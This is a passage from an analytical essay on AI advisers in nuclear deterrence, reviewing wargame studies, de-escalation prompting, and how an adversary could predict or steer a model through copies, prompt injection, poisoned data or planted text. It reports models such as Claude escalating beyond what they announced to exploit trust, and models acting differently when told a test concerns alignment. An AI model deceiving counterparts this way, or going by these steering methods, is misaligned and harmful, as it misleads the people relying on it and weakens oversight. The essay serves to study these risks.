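| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 850 | Threaten to destroy major cities |
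| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A threat to destroy cities won less territory if neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon. The rules therefore gave each model an incentive to escalate further than its opponent, and sometimes to use a nuclear weapon before threatening to destroy cities.

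### Whether the models did what they announced

Payne counted an action as matching its announcement if the two were within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Matched | Went further | Did less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |

How often Claude's actions matched its announcements varied with the level of violence. Below a value of 200, they matched 84 percent of the time. Between 200 and 500, they matched only 27 percent of the time and went further than announced 70 percent of the time. Above 500, they matched 40 percent of the time and went further 60 percent of the time. Payne thinks Claude built up trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. In *Shall we play a game?*, a blog post about the tournament, Payne (2026) quotes Claude's explanation that its opponent probably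 expected restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

The scale may explain part of this pattern. Most conventional actions are 10 points apart, so a model that announced artillery exchanges (60) and then launched an all-out conventional war (100) would count as having kept its word. Between 175 and 950, neighbouring actions are at least 75 points apart. A model that always went one step further than it had announced would therefore be scored as honest in a conventional war but mostly deceptive in a nuclear one. However, some of the gaps between what Claude announced and what it did were much larger than one step. In one game, it announced that it was moving tactical nuclear weapons forward but instead threatened to destroy GPT-5.2's cities.

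If Northland behaved this way, Southland would have good reason to believe its threats but little reason to believe its assurances. If Northland announced that it would send only a few ships to Midland, Southland should expect at least that many. Claude's opponents didn't draw this conclusion, although they could see its recent record. They rated its announcements highly credible 51 percent of the time, about as often as GPT-5.2's.

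Gemini was hard to predict in both directions, and its opponents rated it highly credible only 21 percent of the time. Like Nixon, it treated this as an advantage, writing that "my reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait". It won only four of its twelve games against the other models. But Payne had told the models that State Beta's leader was unpredictable, and Claude wrote in similar terms when it played that role. He reports that each model kept its general style when it changed sides, so the role is unlikely to fully explain Gemini's behavior.

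### GPT-5.2 under a deadline

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models. It usually said it would show restraint and then did, so its opponents learned they could keep advancing. Payne points out that it had the wrong kind of credibility, because opponents were confident it wouldn't punish them.

With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of eight games. Its highest action in a typical game rose from 175 on the escalation scale (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening to destroy cities and giving a final warning). Opponents judged its resolve highly credible in 67 percent of ratings, up from 43 percent.

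In one of these games, GPT-5.2 faced Gemini and had been told that defeat would mean the end of its government. On turn 18 it made a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack. On turn 19 Gemini predicted another conventional move. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

GPT-5.2's explanation in another game suggests why the deadline mattered. It was behind on the last turn of the race for minerals, and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". It used a nuclear weapon and won. A threat of retaliation has little force on the last turn of a game, because nothing afterwards counts. Touchent's board game, in which GPT-5.2 launched nuclear weapons in most runs, has the same feature, since a summit would permanently freeze the situation after a single round. Real wars have no last turn, but a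 government that expects to fall within days may also care little about later punishment. Southland's leaders might reason that way if they thought losing the port would bring them down.

Payne acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate the deadline's effect, because the games with deadlines also used different and often more threatening scenarios. He mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 showed restraint in a first-strike scenario with no enforced deadline, which supports his explanation. Playing every scenario both with and without a deadline would be a better test.

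### Whether threats worked

Payne found that opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions. The mildest action in this category is announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. For actions valued at 450 or more, which he calls tactical use, he reports 18 percent in the paper's main text and 14 percent (four of 28 cases) in an appendix. In his blog post, Payne mistakenly applies the 25 percent figure to tactical nuclear use, which makes nuclear strikes look more effective than they were.

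He also counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated after 27 percent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude made 34. They had similar success, even though GPT-5.2 often did less than it had threatened.

These figures don't mean that deterrence failed three times out of four, because Payne's method counts a threat as a failure whenever the opponent doesn't de-escalate. Suppose Southland holds the port and Northland threatens a nuclear strike if Southland's troops advance on Midland's capital. If the troops stay where they are, the threat may have worked, but it would still count as a failure. The method is better suited to compellence, where the target has to stop or reverse something. Even then, to judge the threats' effect, we would need to know how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary moves, which Payne doesn't report. Every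 game also began with one side already pressing for an advantage, so the tournament leaves out crises that a threat might have prevented.

Eight of the 30 actions available in Payne's simulations were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 45 choices, or about 7 percent. Payne doesn't count this as a concession, but if Southland withdrew its troops from the port, Northland would have achieved what it wanted.

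The instructions gave the models strong reasons not to make concessions. In the alliance scenario, backing down would make allies defect, and in another scenario, defeat "would signal terminal decline". Still, it is striking that a model facing defeat never tried a symbolic concession. Even a believable threat is of little use when the target relies on an adviser that won't recommend backing down.

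Credibility alone didn't determine how violent a game became. In a game between two copies of Claude and another between two copies of GPT-5.2, each side found the other highly credible. The Claude game ended after seven turns, by which time one side had threatened to destroy the other's cities. The GPT-5.2 game lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went further than saying that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Each copy of GPT-5.2 had good reason to expect restraint from the other.

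### Accidents that looked deliberate

Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. The chance depended on how likely the model thought a miscalculation was. Only the side whose action was replaced learned that the escalation was an accident.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns. The prompts invited models to consider telling their opponents about the accidents, but none did. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". Gemini wrote after one of its own that it would take advantage of looking like a madman.

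In these games, the models mistook accidents for deliberate attacks. Pessimists worry about the opposite mistake, that Southland might dismiss a deliberate warning as a software error, but what the models did is closer to what Jervis would have predicted. It isn't clear how they could have avoided it, since nothing in the game distinguished an accident from a deliberate attack, and an opponent who claimed an accident could have been lying. Human governments can offer evidence that an attack was an accident, such as by withdrawing the unit responsible or letting the other side inspect the damage.

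The accident rule also caused two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear attacks. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and tactical strikes in the other. Its restraint didn't prevent the attacks because it had already brought each crisis to a point where one accident could cause one. Gemini chose the third attack itself, on the fourth turn of a scenario whose instructions included the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action".

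Accidents like these are also a poor basis for brinkmanship, because an opponent that mistakes them for aggression may conclude that complying won't make it safer.

### Why one test finds 2 percent and another 95

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games (95 percent). Accounts of his work often confuse this with nuclear signalling, which means threats, alerts and other steps short of use. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the figure for signalling. According to the paper, at least one side signalled in every game, and both did in 95 percent of them. The table shows in how many of its 14 games each model reached each level of escalation, including by accident.

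| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | "Tactical use" or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

The count of tactical nuclear use is probably a little too high because it includes every action valued at 450 or more, and two of those actions are threats against cities. Payne mentions three occasions when a model made such a threat without using nuclear weapons to give it full effect, so up to three of the 20 games may have involved no nuclear strike.

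Payne's result still seems to contradict that of Jensen and colleagues, in whose benchmark no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers about escalation. Much of the difference arises because Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers, while Payne counted games that contained at least one nuclear action. His reported totals imply that between 5 and 11 percent of the about 650 choices in his 21 games reached the level he calls tactical use.

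In an average game, the two sides made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 percent of games would include at least one strike. Repetition can therefore explain about half of Payne's figure. The rest probably comes from his scenarios, his scoring and the way a crisis develops, since each side has to respond to the other's nuclear threats.

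A benchmark question also ends once the model answers. Most of the nuclear answers in Jensen and colleagues' test were threats, and the models never learned whether those threats worked. In Payne's games, an opponent could ignore a threat, and the model then had to carry it out, make another one or accept a loss. Northland's president faces this choice after Southland takes the port, and a one-question test can't reproduce it. How rarely a model recommends a nuclear strike when first asked is therefore weak evidence of what it will recommend after its threats fail.

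### Models, their training or the rules of the game

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call it a "category error" to treat games between models as wargames, because a wargame is a way of studying how people think under pressure. A game between models provides evidence only about models. In a wargame, Northland's generals draw on their careers, habits and fears, and afterwards they can discuss why they acted as they did.

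This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what human leaders would do. It matters less for learning what a model would advise, and Panda and Reddie accept that the games can help with that.

Some researchers think models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The best-known books on nuclear strategy, including Schelling's, are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both of the 2024 studies, also suspects the training data. "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," she said in remarks reported by The Decoder, though she added that nobody really knows why.

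GPT-4-Base's behaviour fits this explanation, since it had learned from text without later training on human feedback and was the most escalatory model in its study. Payne thinks human feedback made GPT-5.2 more restrained, and that a deadline could overcome the restraint. Panda and Reddie report nearly the opposite, saying that he blames human feedback for making models escalate.

Training texts can't be the whole explanation, because the same model behaved very differently in different games. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the cause may be the goals that researchers give the models. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and ran a game in which two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. They tried three versions, each only a few times:

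1. Both sides set their own goals. They held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.
2. Red also received new tactical nuclear weapons. Both sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations.
3. Red received an explicit goal, to settle the dispute on its own terms. The game ended in nuclear war.

League and Dawson's players could also propose any move, whereas Payne's had to choose from a list. League and Dawson say they can't tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only whether players have an assigned goal and whether they choose from a list.

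Some evidence supports the suggestion that models escalate because of the goals they are given. Rivera and colleagues gave every country goals, and some of the countries wanted to change the world order. Payne's scenarios told the models what they would lose by backing down. But goals can't explain everything. In Payne's alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Most likely, a model's training affects how it responds to a goal, and neither training nor goals produce these results alone.

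Even if goals turned out to be the main cause, that would not be reassuring for deterrence, because a state that wants nothing from its neighbour doesn't need deterring. If Southland's leaders want the port, they will probably ask their model how to get it, so League and Dawson's third version is the most relevant. Northland needs to know whether its threats would change that model's advice, but none of the three versions can show this because nobody varied the threats.

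League and Dawson noticed another problem in a separate set of games about the Napoleonic Wars. France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened in the game. The models seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to the situation. An opponent's threats can't deter a model that does this, because they don't affect what it does next.

Models may also behave differently because they know they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that all 20 models it examined became less willing to start a war when told that the test was about alignment, meaning whether an AI system acts as its developers intend. Describing the test as a game can have the opposite effect. Touchent found that several models refused to answer a direct question about launching nuclear weapons but answered when it was part of a game. A laboratory could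 therefore make the same model look safer or more dangerous by changing how it describes the test.

### Making models less likely to escalate

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that much of the alarm is premature because users can reduce escalation with simple changes. They reran Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. They tried lower temperatures and short additions to the prompt, running each ten times. The scoring system gave −2 points to a peaceful action such as starting peace talks and 60 to a nuclear attack.

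| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask for a plan that balances goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask for ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting was more effective than adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation, which reduced the score by only 8 percent. That request and the lowest temperature each cut violent actions by more than 80 percent. The request also reduced nuclear attacks to zero, although the ten original runs had included only about six.

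None of the changes stopped escalation altogether. The average score on the last day was 11.1 without any change and about 6.5 with the best one. Elbaum and Panter tested only one model and say that others would need separate tests. Their neutral scenario also had no deadline that could bring defeat, so we don't know whether the same request would have restrained GPT-5.2 on the last turn of a game it was losing.

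A lower score isn't always better for deterrence. Nobody had attacked anyone at the start of the neutral scenario, so the experiment mainly shows that these changes make a model less likely to start a conflict, which strengthens assurance. But a model told to look for ways to de-escalate might also recommend a weaker response to a real invasion.

Suppose Northland's model has a 30 percent chance of ordering a strike if Southland invades and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. With the payoffs used earlier, a gain of 10 from an unpunished invasion and a loss of 100 from a strike, Southland stays out. If a new prompt reduced both chances by 57 percent, they would fall to about 13 and 4 percent, and Southland would do very slightly better by invading. Northland would be safer from an accidental war but could no longer deter the invasion. If the prompt reduced only the chance of a strike when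 Southland doesn't invade, deterrence would become stronger.

Elbaum and Panter's scoring can't distinguish between these two effects, and they note that it doesn't measure whether countries achieved their goals. This matters because restraint can lead to defeat. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of the three models, and it lost when its opponents took advantage of this.

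Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, call for more research on the safety of language models in open-ended wargames, where players can propose their own moves. Before relying on a model in a crisis, a government could also require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Engineers prepare safety cases for nuclear power stations and railways. The one for Northland's model would have to cover long crises, deadlines, failed threats and accidents, and show that the model responds differently to an invasion and a withdrawal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* maintains that there is not yet a way to verify that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

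## Whether an adversary can predict or steer the agent

If Southland had a copy of Northland's model, it could run the same tests as Northland. Many capable models are open-weight, which means their developers publish the files needed to run them. Mistral and Meta, whose models NATO's version of Maven can use, have published some of theirs. With a copy, Southland could estimate how Northland's adviser would respond to an invasion before sending any troops, and could also practise changing the advice.

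### Estimating the response from a copy

Suppose Southland's analysts write a file describing the seizure of the port, run it 1,000 times, and get a recommendation to strike in 100 of the runs. They estimate the model's strike rate, *r*, at 10 percent. If the runs are independent, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

√(r(1 − r) / n) = √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095

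or about one percentage point. About 95 percent of such estimates will be within two points of the true rate.

With the payoffs used earlier, a risk of just over 9 percent deters Southland if staying out is safe. 1,000 runs are therefore too few to tell whether a 10 percent rate is high enough, but 10,000 runs would cut the standard error to 0.3 points. A government could easily do that many, since Jensen and colleagues collected far more responses for their benchmark.

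The formula covers only one file, and Southland doesn't know exactly what Northland's staff will write. Jensen and colleagues treat each scenario, not each response, as the unit of analysis, because answers to the same scenario tend to be similar. Suppose Southland writes 50 plausible files and runs each 20 times, for the same total of 1,000 runs. If the model's true rate varies between files with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the average is about 2.3 points. Running each file a million times would reduce it only to 2.1. To reduce it further, Southland would need more files, and they would have to resemble the one Northland's staff will write.

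Southland could also use the copy to look for an invasion plan that wouldn't lead the model to strike, but this search could make a plan look safer than it is. Suppose the analysts test 200 plans 100 times each, and the true strike rate is 10 percent for every plan. There is a 79 percent chance that at least one plan will draw three strikes or fewer. Southland might choose that plan, believing the risk to be 3 percent or less, and invade when the true risk should have deterred it. The analysts could catch the mistake by testing the chosen plan again with fresh runs.

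Accurate prediction can also help Northland. If its model recommends a strike after an invasion and almost never otherwise, Southland could confirm this by testing a copy of the model. That would make Northland's threat to strike if invaded more believable, along with its assurance that it won't strike otherwise. But Northland would hesitate to hand over a copy that an enemy could search for weaknesses.

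### What the copy leaves out

A model's answer depends on more than its published files. Northland's staff would give it standing instructions that Southland can't see, and intelligence that Southland doesn't know Northland has. They might also fine-tune it (train it further) on their own examples, such as past war games. Each of these could shift the response rate by far more than one point, and Southland couldn't detect the shift by running the public version more times. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, adding two sentences changed one model's rate of nuclear recommendations by eight points.

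Testing a different model is a poor way to predict how an agent will behave. When Jensen and colleagues compared their eight models in pairs, answers about escalation differed significantly in 27 of the 28 pairs. Knowing the model's name may not be enough either when a company runs the model on its own computers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that in one security test, safety filters redirected 23 percent of runs to an older model. Vetted customers can use the same underlying model with looser filters, so an outsider testing the public service might be studying a somewhat different system from theirs.

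The language a model reasons in can matter even more. In Touchent's board game, some models launched nuclear weapons much less often in Japanese than in English. The table shows how often three of these models launched, as a percentage of 30 runs.

| Model and position | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93 | 17 | 90 | 97 |
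| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90 | 43 | 57 | 57 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, winning | 53 | 13 | 100 | 100 |

With 30 runs, the standard error is at most about nine percentage points, but Gemini's rate ranges from 13 to 100 percent. If Southland tested the right model in the wrong language, its estimate could be precise but badly wrong.

Southland would mainly need to know which language the model reasons in. When Claude Sonnet was winning, telling it to reason in Japanese about an English prompt cut its launch rate from 93 to 37 percent. The rate was 80 percent when only the prompt was in Japanese, a difference that could be due to chance, and 7 percent when both the prompt and the reasoning were.

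Touchent suggests that Japanese evokes the human cost of nuclear weapons. Sonnet mentioned moral considerations more often in Japanese, although the prompt contained none. In the English runs alone, it launched in one of the 13 where it used moral vocabulary and in 11 of the other 17. But the model produces its reasoning and its decision together, so we can't tell whether one caused the other. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, which may have affected the results, although Gemini showed the effect too. Five of the nine models, including the four that nearly always launched, showed no effect of language.

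Fewer launches don't necessarily mean weaker deterrence. In Japanese, Sonnet still launched 90 percent of the time when it was losing but rarely otherwise, so its decision depended more on the situation than in English. Opus's decision depended less on the situation in Japanese, because it launched half as often as in English when losing and never launched when winning in either language. Touchent varied which side was ahead, not whether the opponent had attacked, so this is only a hint of how language might affect a threat and an assurance.

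### When both sides use the same model

Northland and Southland could end up with the same open-weight model without intending to. Each could then check how the other's software might interpret its moves. For example, before sending its launchers out of their garrison, Northland could have its copy assess the movement from Southland's side. This might prevent some of the misunderstandings that worry Zatsepina, though the two governments would still have different instructions, data and goals.

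The shared model would also make the two sides more likely to make the same mistake together. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of misreading an ambiguous radar track as an attack. If their errors were unrelated, both would misread it 0.25 percent of the time. With the same model and similar data, that chance could approach 5 percent. If both did misread it, neither staff would be calm enough to reassure the other. Sharing a model doesn't guarantee restraint either. In Payne's tournament, two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed cautious, while two copies of Claude escalated to a threat against cities.

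### Ways to influence an adviser

States have long tried to deceive each other's intelligence services. With a copy of Northland's AI adviser, Southland could privately test versions of a deception and see which one works before trying it on Northland.

False sensor data could make a real invasion look like an exercise. This deception is difficult where many different sensors watch the same area. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, an article about how the structure of military networks affects nuclear risk, argues that software can often identify and discard bad data from one or two sensors. An attacker would do more damage by attacking a hub that combines data from many sensors.

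Planted documents could reach the model through news sites, captured files or intercepted messages. Some might contain false reports, as in ordinary deception, and others might contain a prompt injection, which is text that a model mistakes for an instruction from its user. A human analyst would be suspicious of a newspaper article that contained an order addressed to a computer, but a model might obey the order. Shanahan also expects adversaries to use faked recordings of leaders and tailored disinformation to distort strategic warning.

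Poisoned training data would affect a model before Northland used it. Southland might publish large amounts of material that portrays its military pressure as harmless, hoping developers would train on it. Southland would have little control over the result, and it might also influence its own advisers if they used the same model.

Public statements are the most ordinary way to steer an agent. Southland's foreign ministry could test drafts of a speech on its copy of Northland's model and choose the one the model rates as most peaceful. Northland could test its threats in the same way, to make Southland's model less likely to miss a condition or mistake a warning for a declaration of war. A clearly worded threat serves both sides, but when governments choose words for their effect on software and not for what they commit the speaker to, readers have reason to ignore those words.

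### How well current models resist planted text

The best public evidence concerns prompt injection against commercial AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack had to make the model do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, hide this from the user. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked on several families of models, so Southland might not need an exact copy of the agent.

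The strongest models have since become harder to attack. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, built a test from the attacks that transferred best between models. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 0.1 percent of cases on the first attempt and 1.0 percent within 15 attempts. The success rate within 15 attempts was 9.2 percent for the most resistant model from another company and between 24 and 53 percent for most others.

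Such scores depend on the attacks in the test. In July 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reported that attackers had a 2.0 percent chance of beating Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts. In September, after Gray Swan added attacks and scenarios and changed some testing conditions, the figure for the same model was 4.8 percent. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found in November that more capable attackers could still defeat models that looked robust on public tests, and that leading open-weight models resisted attacks poorly. A foreign intelligence service would probably be a more capable attacker than most.

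Repeated attempts matter because Southland could make them on its own copy of the agent, where failures would have no consequences. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier test in which a strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on the first attempt, 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been about 99 percent. The difference suggests that attacks almost always fail in some situations and succeed easily in others, and a copy would help Southland find out which situations are vulnerable.

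Slanting an adviser's judgement may be easier than giving it orders. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks that tamper with how a model carries out its task instead of telling it to do something else. These attacks succeeded between 11 and 23 percent of the time across five undefended models, and a defence based on prompting lowered the rate by at most three percentage points for four of them. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of instructions hidden in source documents, also suggests this. Orders to override the user's instructions never worked on Claude Sonnet 5, but attacks of all kinds succeeded 10.7 percent of the time on average. The average was 55.8 percent for the much older GPT-4o and over 83 percent for three small open-weight models.

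Officers may get no warning that an attack has happened. In *INFUSE* (2026), attackers compromised 19.6 percent of runs on average, and no model openly refused in more than 1 percent of them.

None of these tests measured whether planted text can change a model's advice about a war. The attackers in Dziemian and colleagues' competition could also see the conversation they were attacking, which Southland normally couldn't, and they didn't have to get their text onto a classified network. But an intelligence system has to read what an enemy writes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 web-browsing scenarios, but also that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

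### What steering does to threats and assurances

Steering an AI model does the most damage to a threat that is believable only because of the model. Suppose Northland's president follows her model half the time and her own judgement otherwise. If Southland invades Midland, the model recommends fighting in half its runs, while her own judgement gives a 5 percent chance of fighting. The overall chance that she fights is 27.5 percent, which is enough to deter Southland. If Southland could reliably reduce the model's rate to 10 percent, the overall chance would fall to 7.5 percent, and Southland would invade. A president with a 30 percent chance of fighting on her own judgement would still fight 20 percent of the time after the same tampering.

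Tampering that works one time in five would reduce the first president's chance of fighting only to 23.5 percent. But Southland might overrate its success and invade anyway. Northland couldn't correct the mistake because it wouldn't know about the tampering, and Southland couldn't reveal it without prompting Northland to fix the weakness. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* lists this kind of incentive to misrepresent the balance of power as a risk of hacking nuclear command systems. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay describe a related difficulty, the cyber commitment problem, in which the owner of a secret advantage is tempted to use it because it may soon disappear.

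Suspicion of tampering can do damage even when nobody has tampered. Suppose Southland is equally likely to withdraw from the port or stay, and Northland's system reports a withdrawal 95 percent of the time when there is one and 5 percent of the time when there isn't. When the system reports a withdrawal, officers can be 95 percent confident in it. If they think there is a 30 percent chance that Southland would successfully fake a withdrawal if it stayed, their confidence falls to 74 percent. Northland may then keep its forces on alert, or even strike, although Southland has complied. A reputation for tampering therefore makes it harder for Southland to benefit from giving in.

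Real warnings can lose their value in the same way. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that small manipulations could lead operators who don't understand the algorithms to distrust everything coming into the system. It considers the risk of escalation greatest when attacks target trust in data. Northland might then fail to respond to a real invasion, or act early because it expected to lose reliable information later.

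### A war game about hacked nuclear command

The war games cited in *Out of the Loop* tested how people respond to such weaknesses, and *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes the games more fully. The 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in the region and claimed it. In the second, the neighbour invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

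The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. Some teams had an exploit, a secret means of cutting off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Some had a vulnerability, meaning the neighbour had such an exploit against them. Some had both, and some had neither. The briefing said that an attack would probably work but that nobody knew how long the effect would last.

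No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21 percent of the teams with only an exploit used them, as did 11 percent of those with both. No team without an exploit did. If the groups were about equal in size, 21 percent is only about six teams, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The vulnerability didn't cause the panic that many scholars had predicted. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. These answers are reassuring about the risk of a sudden first strike, but less so about deterrence, since a state that doubts its weapons may not carry out its threats.

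Confidence in the exploit was more dangerous. In the second scenario, 82 percent of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92 percent of those with both an exploit and a vulnerability. More than 30 percent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Forty-three teams planned to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of them relied on a cyberattack, often together with conventional strikes. Although the briefing described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same words, players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability.

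Southland's leaders might be similarly overconfident about steering Northland's adviser. They would have less reason for confidence, because the exploit in the game could stop a launch, while misleading an adviser only makes a launch less likely. The teams in the game also had no AI advisers and faced no live opponent who could discover an attack and respond.

Some vulnerable teams gave lower-ranking commanders authority to launch, or planned to automate the launch. One told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and informed the neighbour. This policy might discourage tampering, but it could also turn a computer fault into a nuclear war. Schneider and colleagues recommend making networks more resilient instead, so that an attacker can't be sure of disabling them. For Northland, this would mean having its adviser draw on more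 sources than Southland can reach, and being able to manage a crisis with the model switched off.

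## Whether human decision-makers filter the agent's advice

Northland may not need to switch its model off if its leaders can recognise and ignore bad advice. The view that human control leaves deterrence largely unchanged depends on their ability to do this, because the president's approval is only a formality if she accepts whatever the model recommends.

People can misjudge a machine's advice in two ways. Besides automation bias, in which they accept it too readily, there is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject it despite good evidence that it is reliable. Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries helped cause two accidents that killed three people, and the crews' habit of relying on automatic settings made the errors worse. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian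 airliner, although the ship's computer had correctly identified it as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

In the port crisis, automation bias could lead Northland to strike because of a false alarm, which weakens assurance. Algorithm aversion could lead it to dismiss a correct warning of an invasion, which weakens the threat.

### An experiment in nine countries

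Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. Participants practised five times and then judged ten pictures with some features hidden. They had seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and they could then change their answer.

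People's reliance on AI advice rose and then fell as their background in AI increased, with background measured as a combination of knowledge, familiarity and experience. Those with the least background changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it.

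The curve shows how much people relied on the AI, not how well they filtered its advice, because the advice was sometimes right and changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. The upper end of the curve also depends on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The survey took place in 2022, and people who have used chatbots every day since then may be at a different point on the curve.

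Self-confidence also affected how often participants changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice picture right did so 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. A president who has managed several crises may therefore be less likely to change her mind on an AI's advice than one facing her first.

### Tests with soldiers and cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Cadets were less likely to adopt a wrong answer from the AI on the easier pictures, where a careful person could check the advice. After adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets did so in about 8 percent of the trials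 where the AI was wrong, compared with about 18 percent for the public.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would mean aversion was far more common than bias. That figure is probably too high. The number of trials in the analysis is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice, which suggests the analysis includes people who had the right answer from the start and so had nothing to change.

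Soldiers may be warier of AI advice when lives are at stake. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) explains that more detailed information closed the gap. The experiments found no automation bias. However, this wariness doesn't show that soldiers can catch the system's errors, since they could reject good and bad recommendations equally often.

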